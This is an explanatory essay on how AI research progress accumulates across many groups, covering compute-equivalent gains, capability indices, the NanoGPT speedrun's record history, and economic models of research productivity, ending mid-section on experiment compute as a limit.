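# Collective progress in AI research: how the small advances of many groups add up

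## What is added up, and how it is measured

Collective progress in AI research is the rise in what AI systems can do that results from the work of many separate groups. A group here is a laboratory, a company team, a university team or an informal set of contributors that mostly chooses its own research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known, but a dozen hobbyists improving a shared piece of code also count. Nobody plans the overall effort, and the companies keep much of what they learn secret. Even so, measured capability rises along fairly regular curves. The frontier, meaning the best capability that any model has reached by a given date, has risen in close to a straight line since September 2024 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many tests.

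Averaging may explain how groups that do not coordinate can produce a regular curve. Suppose that groups make n independent improvements a year, and that the sizes of these improvements have a standard deviation as large as their mean. The yearly total then fluctuates by roughly 1/√n of its value, or by half if n is 4 and a tenth if n is 100. Many small, unrelated advances would therefore add up to a smooth line even though each one came as a surprise. But a smooth line is weak evidence of averaging. The curve could look much the same if companies bought steadily more computing power every year and nobody had any new ideas, or if progress rested on a few large inventions whose benefit grows as developers train bigger models.

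These explanations lead to different forecasts, because extending a curve means assuming that whatever made it regular will continue. If the curve is regular because it averages the work of many groups, it should hold as long as there are enough groups and untried ideas, and losing any one group would hardly matter. But if its regularity depends on spending, the curve will bend when spending slows, however many researchers are at work. A forecast therefore requires some explanation of why the curve is regular, and finding one requires breaking the total into its parts.

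### The inputs to a better model

A developer who wants a better model can use more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. The developer can also give the model more data to learn from, such as text, code, images or practice problems. A third option is to find a better technique, meaning a change to a model's design, data, training procedure or supporting software that developers can reuse in other models. Examples include filtering junk out of the training text and the rotary embedding, a way of encoding the order of words.

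The border between data and techniques is blurry. A billion more pages of text are data, while a method for picking out the useful pages is a technique, because it also works on the next billion pages. The combined effect of techniques is usually called algorithmic progress, defined as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most estimates put this fall at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars. Epoch AI says in a newsletter essay that the name is probably a misnomer, since much of the fall may come from better data. It prefers the term software progress, and its *AI software progress* page lists data quality alongside algorithms and training techniques. The older name is still common, and in its wide sense it includes better data.

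Experiments also take computing power, which is easy to overlook. Before committing to a large training run, a group can train many smaller models, with and without a candidate technique, and discard most of them. The finished model's training compute does not include these experiments. A model trained with little compute may therefore depend on a search that used a lot of it, and a group with few chips may have good ideas that it cannot test.

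Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, similarly leaves some compute uncounted. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older language model, BERT, using about 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% is a reasonable figure for DistilBERT's own training, but it excludes the compute needed to train BERT first.

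### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers generally use training compute as a common unit for comparing different kinds of advances, such as a better data filter and a new network design. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect.

For a language model, the effect of an advance is often a lower loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, which its developers kept out of training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. If the probability were always 1/4, the loss would be about 1.39.

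Suppose that an existing recipe needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss of 2, and that with some new technique 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP is enough. The technique reaches the same loss with half the compute, so it has a gain of 2. In symbols, if L_old(C) and L_new(C) are the losses at training compute C without and with the technique, the gain g is the number for which

L_new(C) = L_old(g × C).

The group can use the gain to train an equally good model with less compute, or it can use the full 10²¹ FLOP and get a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Researchers call the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP the run's effective compute, which is the gain multiplied by the training compute.

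On Epoch AI's graph of capability against compute, a better technique shifts the whole line to the left, but the new line may not be parallel to the old one. A technique might have a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at 10²¹ FLOP and 5 at 10²³ FLOP. A technique whose gain changes with the amount of training compute is called scale-dependent, and its gain means little unless the amount of compute is also given. Small experiments can therefore lead researchers to badly overestimate or underestimate such a technique.

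Gains multiply, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. If one technique with a gain of 4 and two techniques with a gain of 2 each work independently, a model that uses all three has a gain of 16. Taking logarithms to base 2 converts each gain into a number of doublings, which can be added: 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. On this scale, the largest technique contributed half of the total. A gain of 1.1 is about 0.14 doublings, so it takes a little over seven such gains to equal a gain of 2. Training compute can be measured on the same scale. If a group quadruples its compute and adopts a technique with a gain of 2, its effective compute rises by three doublings, two from the added compute and one from the technique.

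All of this arithmetic assumes that the gains are independent. Two techniques that remove the same inefficiency will together give less than the product of their separate gains.

### Two yardsticks for whole models

Loss works well for judging a single technique but rather poorly for comparing finished models from different groups. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt perplexity, which is loss in another form, as a shared metric. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but noted that it covers only pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Perplexity also varies with the data and with how a developer splits text into pieces. Most comparisons between groups therefore start from benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks.

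The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model, computed from many benchmarks; Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index gave the number as 41 in June 2026. A single benchmark is of use only for a while, because models soon score near 100% on it, and two models have often not taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting all the scores at once. Each model m has a capability C_m, each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and the expected score is

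score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Easy and hard benchmarks can be placed on the same scale because some models have been tested on both an easy and a middling benchmark, and others on both a middling and a hard one. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not assume that capability rises steadily over time.

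The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. The record in November 2026 was 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached on its release (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

One number cannot show what a model is good at, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI also accepts that the index overestimates models that developers have tuned to do well on benchmarks. Scores also change when Epoch adds data or changes the fit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 166 in Epoch AI's September figures and 169 in those of Bogaart and colleagues two months later. Comparisons between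 models should therefore use scores from the same edition.

A more basic doubt is whether equal steps on the ECI mean equal progress in capability. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory ten points are equally impressive anywhere on it. This is true within the formula, where each extra point multiplies the odds corresponding to a model's expected score by a constant factor, about 1.23 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He seems to be right about capability itself, since equal steps in test odds need not be equal steps in anything people want done. A straight line on the ECI describes benchmark scores, and reading it as constant progress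 in capability requires a further assumption.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this unit, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each. The model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

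A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task; a model that succeeds is typically several times faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour job, because METR's professionals come to each task without background, much as a new hire would, and a program can check the result, whereas most paid work depends on context and has no automatic score. Even within METR's suite, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons can be very different outside software. METR (2026) put those for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter. It put its usual error bars at about a factor of two each way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google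 show far shorter horizons on real research work.

Equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A shortage of long tasks also weakens measurements at the top of the scale. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it was using in mid-2026, and had already warned in March that results were growing more sensitive to analysis choices (METR, 2026). An update published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and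 more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. This relationship is logarithmic, so the same models can show linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon.

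### From one experiment to a higher frontier

A technique has to get through several steps before it can raise the frontier. A group tries something, usually on a small model, and gets a slightly lower loss. The difference may be luck, since two runs of the same recipe with different random starting values also differ a little. It may also be real but disappear in larger models. The result holds up if it appears again in more runs, with more compute, or when other groups try it.

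After one group makes an advance, other groups have to take it up. Diffusion is this spread of a technique or capability, through papers, shared code or people who change jobs. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, lets outsiders study its design directly. Distillation lets a group acquire some of a stronger model's capabilities without learning how its makers achieved them. The lag between two groups is the time from when the first reaches a capability level to when the second does. A short lag does not prove that anything spread, because the second group may have reached that level independently.

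The effects also have to combine. If two groups separately find improvements that each give a gain of a factor of 1.5, the combined gain is 2.25 only if somebody uses both in one model and they don't address the same problem.

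## How small gains multiply: the public record of the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its entrants combine techniques in public, whereas companies mostly do so in private. Each entrant starts from the code of the current record, changes something, and publishes the new code for the next entrant. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

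### The contest and its rules

Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 processors and must train a model until its loss on held-out pages of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, is 3.28 or lower. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 27. The target matches GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 family. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reproduced that model in May 2024 using the program llm.c, and his 45-minute run became the first record. Keller Jordan started the contest from that run and, with Jeremy Bernstein, Brendan Rappazzo and colleagues, published the rules, code and list of records in the repository *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024).

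Entrants may change almost anything about the model or its training, but they must keep the same stream of training tokens. They also may not use certain compiler settings that shorten the run by a few seconds but can add half an hour before it starts. To rule out a lucky run, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss is at or below 3.28.

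Entrants who speed up the code without changing how the model learns can skip the statistical test. In 2025 the holder of record 24 ran it anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, had a loss of 3.281, just above the 3.28 target. Jordan decided that the likely cause was a numerical constant he had changed himself, and he let the records stand.

The rule that fixes the tokens excludes many possible improvements. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one entrant reached 2.77 minutes with a better tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Jordan listed the run as notable but not a record. A better filter for the training text would break the same rule, so the contest provides almost no evidence about gains from data.

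### From 45 minutes to 1.43

In April 2026 METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Record 1 is Karpathy's baseline, so there were 76 improvements. The 76th root of 31 is about 1.046, so the average improvement made the program about 4.6% faster. Adding up 76 gains of 4.6% would give only a 4.5-fold speed-up, but the gains multiply because each entrant speeds up a program that already contains all the earlier changes. A 5% gain saves about two minutes on a 45-minute run and about nine seconds on a three-minute run, but it divides the time by the same factor in both cases.

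Each record's gain is the previous time divided by the new one. When these ratios are multiplied, the intermediate times cancel, leaving 45/1.43, so the calculation doesn't require the gains to be independent. But each ratio measures a change on top of the recipe current that week, and the same change might produce a larger or smaller gain if tried alone or two years later. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), which describes a similar contest for models of relational databases, warns that its entries are "chronological records, not controlled comparisons", and adds a separate set of matched runs to measure each change's effect.

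The gains were also very uneven around the average of 4.6%. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*'s list, the first 19 improvements took under eight months and made training 15 times faster, or about 15% per record. The next 57 took fourteen months and made it 2.1 times faster, or about 1.3% per record. (The first three records by AI agents were of ordinary size for their time, at 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% according to *Aster* (2026).) The first quarter of the improvements thus supplied almost four of the five doublings in speed. Five big steps, records 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12, multiply to 5.0, and the other 71 improvements multiply to 6.3, so either set alone would have fallen far short of the total factor of 31. The big steps are large partly because some records combined several changes, with at least four in record 5 and three in record 9.

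Progress was also uneven over time. Nobody set a record between June and October 2024. Then the time fell more than tenfold in fifteen weeks, and from January to July 2025 it stayed near three minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the 16 changes that cut it another 20% by October, each saving roughly half a second to four seconds. Its author, who does not work in AI, made most of those changes in his free time.

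We should expect such bursts when a few people do most of the work. Jordan's name is on every record from 2 to 10, and a contributor with the username classiclarryd set nine of the fifteen from 26 to 40. The count of 36 contributors therefore overstates how much the ups and downs of individual effort averaged out. If one or two of the most active contributors get busy elsewhere, the curve goes flat for months.

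The gain from a single late record is also hard to trust. When Jordan retimed record 21 under stricter rules and with newer software, the same recipe took 3.01 minutes instead of 2.93. That difference is larger than the gain from all but two of the next twenty records. The total speedup is much more reliable, because an error of a few percent barely changes a factor of 31.

Since early 2025 the gains have stayed fairly steady in size. METR (2026) examined records 19 to 82 in a July note and found no decline in the average proportional speed-up. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, and an AI judge's estimates were roughly similar. METR calls these figures highly uncertain. If each 1% kept taking 16 hours, halving the training time once more would take about 70 such gains and 1,100 hours.

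The list omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many ideas entrants try for each one that works. The post on the 20% drop recommends having twenty bad ideas first as the best way to find a good one, which may give some sense of the ratio.

The record has kept falling. In June 2026 the company Recursive reported that its automated research system had cut it from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 (*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, 2026). Wang (2026) gave the new time as 77.34 seconds and linked to the project's repository. By either figure, the new run is about 35 times faster than Karpathy's.

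### An optimizer, a library and a changed number

Record 3, from October 2024, introduced an optimizer called Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters would lower the loss, into an update. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, so their updates are matrices too. An update matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where S holds the update's strength in each of several independent directions. Usually a few directions are strong and many are weak. Muon replaces G with roughly UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength.

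Computing U and V exactly at every step would take far too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down and repeats the following replacement five times:

X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

The result is imprecise, with strengths between about 0.68 and 1.13, but Jordan found that this makes little difference to training. The procedure adds less than 2% to the running time.

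Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of 1.26. Two of the next three records came from refining it and spreading its work across the eight processors, which brought the combined factor to about 1.6 within two weeks. Even this invention drew on several sources. Jordan and others had worked out many of its details in an earlier speedrun on image recognition, and Bernstein had sent them a draft of his paper with Laker Newhouse, which suggested the kind of iteration that Muon uses. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon.

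Record 12 came from adopting a new software tool. In a language model's attention layers, each token draws on earlier tokens, and the amount of computation depends on how many pairs of tokens the processor compares. The programming library PyTorch had just gained FlexAttention, which lets programmers specify which pairs to compare and runs the chosen pattern efficiently. One entrant moved the contest's code to FlexAttention and replaced blocks of 1,024 tokens with sequences of about 64,000. This cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, a factor of 1.43 and a larger speedup than Muon brought when it first appeared. METR uses the record as an example of a fairly shallow contribution, because the sophisticated part was the library, which its developers had not built for the contest. The change also made later records possible, including one that starts training with a short attention window and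 widens it as training goes on.

For record 18, in January 2025, the same entrant cut the time from 3.57 minutes to 3.4, a factor of 1.05, by changing a single number. Since record 9, the contest's code had used logit softcapping, following Google's open-weight model Gemma 2. This technique squeezes a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens into a fixed range before the model turns them into probabilities. The entrant lowered the cap from 30 to 15.

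Muon saved six and a half minutes and the new cap saved ten seconds, so Muon looks almost forty times as important when the gains are measured in minutes. On the logarithmic scale, it was slightly less than five times as important.

### Where the ideas came from

METR sorted all 77 records by the depth and origin of the idea behind each. It used four levels of depth: shallow (tuning a setting or installing a library), moderate (an adaptation that takes expertise), deep (a novel idea, or a surprising borrowing from another field) and breakthrough (new research that others adopt widely). METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon. For origin, METR recorded whether entrants 
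imported a technique directly from a paper or library, adapted it with significant changes, or invented it in the contest.

The total speed-up was 31x, and shallow and moderate records together supplied a factor of about 21. Because the gains multiply, the deep and breakthrough records supplied the remaining factor of 31/21, or about 1.5. By origin, METR credits imported ideas with 6.7x, adapted ones with 3.0x and invented ones with 1.6x, which multiply to 32x and match the total within rounding. Measured in doublings, imports account for a little over half of the speed-up, adaptations for about a third and inventions for about a seventh.

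Invention matters more than its small share of the speedup suggests. The share is small mainly because most of the inventions came after the easy gains had been made. Muon, which gave a speedup of 1.26 times, was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. Those roughly 19 later inventions combine to a speedup of about 1.27 times, or 1.3% each, which is the average for late records of any kind. Everything the entrants imported was also an invention somewhere else first.

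The labels are rough. A METR researcher assigned them with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and a record that combines four changes of different kinds gets only one label. The definition of a breakthrough also includes wide adoption, and a technique from early 2026 has had little time to spread. METR's broad finding, that borrowed ideas supplied most of the speed-up and fairly ordinary ideas contributed a lot, would probably hold if the records were labeled differently, though the exact factors might change.

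### Why 6.5-fold a year and 1.6-fold a year can both be right

A factor of 31 in 22 months is about 6.5 a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), starts from the same records and gets about 1.6 a year, mostly because he treats the speedrun as a stand-in for progress in GPT-2-style training from 2019 to 2026 and spreads the gain over seven years. He also counts FLOP instead of minutes, but this changes little, since he estimates that gains that did not reduce the number of operations, such as better use of the chips, amount to a factor of only 1.1. Dividing 31 by 1.1 leaves 28, and the seventh root of 28 is 1.61.

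The repository's own figures support this. By early 2025 the recipe was 15 times faster than the baseline and needed almost 14 times fewer tokens (0.73 billion instead of 10 billion), so nearly all of the speed-up came from learning the same amount from less text.

Seven years is the better period for estimating how fast the field finds new techniques. The early entrants mostly added techniques that researchers had already published, such as rotary embeddings and query-key normalisation. The 6.5 therefore measures how quickly a few people could combine several years of other people's work. After record 20, when entrants had already used much of that work, training became 2.1 times faster in fourteen months, or about 1.9 times a year, which is close to Gundlach's figure.

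How much a speedrun can gain from known improvements depends on its baseline. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an 81-fold speed-up, from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, in a similar contest for models of tabular data. The baseline in that contest processed one dataset at a time in full 32-bit precision, which left plenty of room for known improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun started from Karpathy's llm.c, which was already well tuned, and this is probably why Gundlach finds so little gain from better use of the chips.

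Gundlach's estimate would be higher if it included improvements in data. He puts the effect of better training text and better use of it at about another 10x, which takes the total to around 300x, or 2.2x a year. He is wary of this number because it relies on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2 and on a single benchmark, HellaSwag, which the newer text may suit. He suspects that higher-quality text alone, with the amount held fixed, gave a 2x to 4x gain.

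Karpathy has a separate estimate from nanochat, his later project for training small chat models, and Willison (2026) quotes his figures from January. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, for about $43,000. With nanochat, Karpathy scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and better training text both contributed. Gundlach estimates that the price of a unit of peak computing speed fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing by that leaves a fall of roughly 54-fold, or 1.8-fold a year.

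| What falls | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun training time | May 2024 to March 2026 | 31x | 6.5x |
| Speedrun training time after record 20 | January 2025 to March 2026 | 2.1x | 1.9x |
| Training compute, same data (Gundlach) | 2019 to 2026 | about 30x | 1.6x |
| Training compute, with better data (Gundlach) | 2019 to 2026 | about 300x | 2.2x |
| Cost of matching GPT-2 (nanochat) | 2019 to 2026 | about 600x | 2.5x |

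### Whether the gains survive in larger models

These figures all come from very small models, and METR cautions that what helps at 124 million parameters may be very different from what matters above 100 billion. The contest offers a few tests of this over a much smaller range of sizes. A second track uses a 350-million-parameter model, which Karpathy's baseline took 5.8 hours to train. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the small track's recipe and finished in 29.3 minutes, about 12 times faster. By then the same techniques had made training the small model 15 times faster, so most of the gain carried over.

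In an earlier test with a larger model, Jordan scaled the recipe of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's baseline. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, while the small model's speed-up at the time was between 3.4 and 3.8. The comparison is loose because one factor measures cost and the other time, but it suggests that the gains shrink somewhat as models grow. Gundlach compared training curves from the repository and found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger ones in the small model.

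Some tricks probably work at only one size. Gundlach mentions learning-rate adjustments and other settings tuned to a particular run. Jordan concedes that methods that impose extra structure on the network, such as logit softcapping (record 18), are unlikely to scale.

The speedrun can also undervalue techniques that help mainly in large models, because it trains only a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues can account for efficiency gains of less than 100x at small scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000x overall.

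Karpathy tries to keep out tricks that only help at one model size, so nanochat's leaderboard rules require an improvement to work across models of different depths. He also rejects code that is too hacky, even if it is faster. Still, many of the improvements behind his $73 run came from the speedrun.

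## What additional groups contribute: duplication, diminishing returns and independent discovery

The speedrun's entrants can copy one another's successes, because every record comes with its code, but they can't see most of one another's failures, so two people may well try the same bad idea. AI companies keep many of their successes secret too, and presumably repeat far more of one another's work. To the extent that they do, doubling the number of groups less than doubles the rate of progress. Economists have a standard equation for research that allows for this duplication.

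### The Jones law

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the equation for whole economies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology. For AI, it tracks algorithmic progress, doubling whenever the training compute needed for a given performance halves. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives its proportional growth rate, which is what people mean by "three times a year":

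g_A = L^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same name for λ.

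The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect the effort needed for new ones. If β is above 0, each 1% improvement takes more effort than the one before, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ones. If β is 0, the effort per 1% stays the same. A negative β would mean that past discoveries make new ones easier to find, by enough to speed up growth.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises fourfold. Since 4^0.5 = 2, the rate of progress doubles, and the average researcher contributes half as much as before. Going from ten equal groups to eleven would raise the rate by about 5%.

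The higher growth rate doesn't last if β is above 0. Suppose β is also 0.5, and A was growing at a rate that would triple it in a year when the number of researchers quadrupled. The growth rate doubles at first, then falls as A rises, and returns to its old level after about eleven months, when A has quadrupled. Without the extra researchers, growth would have slowed further, so in the long run A ends up four times as high as it would have been. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, distinguishes models in which a larger population raises the long-run growth rate from models in which it raises only the long-run level. Here, β = 0 gives the first result and β > 0 the second.

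For A to keep growing at a constant rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Writing g_L for the growth rate of effort, this means that λ × g_L = β × g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_L.

Steady progress therefore requires growing effort. If λ and β are equal, A triples every year only if research effort triples every year. With a constant number of researchers, A would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

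Many earlier models set λ to 1 and β to 0, which implies that an economy with twice as many researchers should grow twice as fast. Jones wrote his paper because he found this inconsistent with the record of industrialised countries. In his model, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. By the same reasoning, AI's steady progress while companies multiplied their staff and chips gives little reason to expect the same pace if the field stops growing.

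### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that β is above 0 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across various industries, products and firms. They found falling research productivity everywhere they looked. For example, keeping up the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much.

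Their data for the whole American economy are harder to interpret. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grew by 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a λ/β of about 0.27, so a 10% rise in research effort would eventually raise productivity by a little under 3%.

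Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested whether these data show that research effort matters at all. They fitted the Jones law with random shocks added and estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). They could not rule out a λ of 0 (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. The estimates are imprecise because effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly over the period, with a correlation of 0.974. For telling λ and β apart, 67 years of such data are about as informative as three uncorrelated observations. The ratio λ/β can be estimated more precisely, at about 0.25, but only if λ is assumed to be above 0.

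This means that the American figures lend little support to any particular value of λ, the number we need to tell what additional groups contribute right away. If λ/β is 1, for example, λ and β could both be 1 or both be 0.2. Doubling the number of researchers immediately doubles the rate of progress in the first case but raises it by only 15% in the second. A eventually doubles in both cases, but much later when the exponents are small. The same difficulty arises in AI, because its inputs and measured capability have both risen fairly smoothly.

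### Estimates for software, and one for AI

Erdil and colleagues could estimate λ and β separately for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, Fishtest, and the number of tests per day does not closely track the engine's progress. To measure A, they converted gains in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect, with 100 Elo points equivalent to about a factor of 2. They measured effort by the number of tests completed per day.

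They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. With that λ, doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%, and running ten times as many would speed it up about 2.5 times. This time they could reject a λ of 0 (p = 0.004), though they still call the evidence weak. Developers may run more tests when the engine seems easy to improve, in which case the estimate attributes to the tests progress that would have been easy anyway.

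Stockfish is also an imperfect guide to rival AI companies. A test on Fishtest is an experiment, so the estimate is better evidence about the effect of adding computing power than of adding people. Everyone working on Stockfish can look up what others have tested, while companies that keep their experiments secret probably duplicate more, which would make λ lower. But people who have never seen one another's plans may try a wider range of ideas.

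For each of four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in that area. Some of these rates are rough. The one for SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true, comes from combining Moore's law with another paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

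| Area | Measure of effort | λ/β | Uncertainty | Yearly growth in effort needed for A to triple every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 3.8x |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 2.1x |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 2.0x |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 1.4x |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 2.8x |

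The ranges in the lower four rows are 90% intervals, and the last column is calculated from the central estimates. Most of these estimates are somewhat above 1, a value that matters for whether AI systems doing research could keep accelerating their own progress. But with one data point per area, the intervals for λ alone are too wide to be useful, such as 0.29 to 6.0 in computer vision.

Forecasters who need a value for λ therefore more or less have to assume one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ/β of 1.25 for software, based on Erdil and colleagues. It sets λ at 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in the next. Ten times the research effort would make progress 2.5 times as fast at the higher value and 1.4 times as fast at the lower.

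For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues put λ/β at about 1. They use an estimate that A triples every year and divide its growth rate by that of research effort. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so effort has also roughly tripled each year, however one weights people and chips. The ratio depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. It would be about 2.1 if A grows tenfold a year, as another estimate they cite suggests, and about 0.4 if A grows 1.5-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small models.

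Dividing the growth rates is also a shortcut, which works when the growth rate of A has been constant for a while. Cunningham and colleagues argue that AI comes close enough to meeting this condition. For Stockfish, though, efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives 2.4, almost three times what Erdil and colleagues got by fitting the whole series. I would therefore not be surprised if the true ratio for AI were well away from 1.

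### Experiment compute as a limit

New researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's compute for research and development went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a shortage of chips limits research, a company that doubles its staff may only lengthen the queue for them.

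How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They replace L in the Jones law with a combination of experiment compute K and labour L:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ sets the importance of compute relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of chips, for example by choosing their experiments better, but they can't if σ is below 1.

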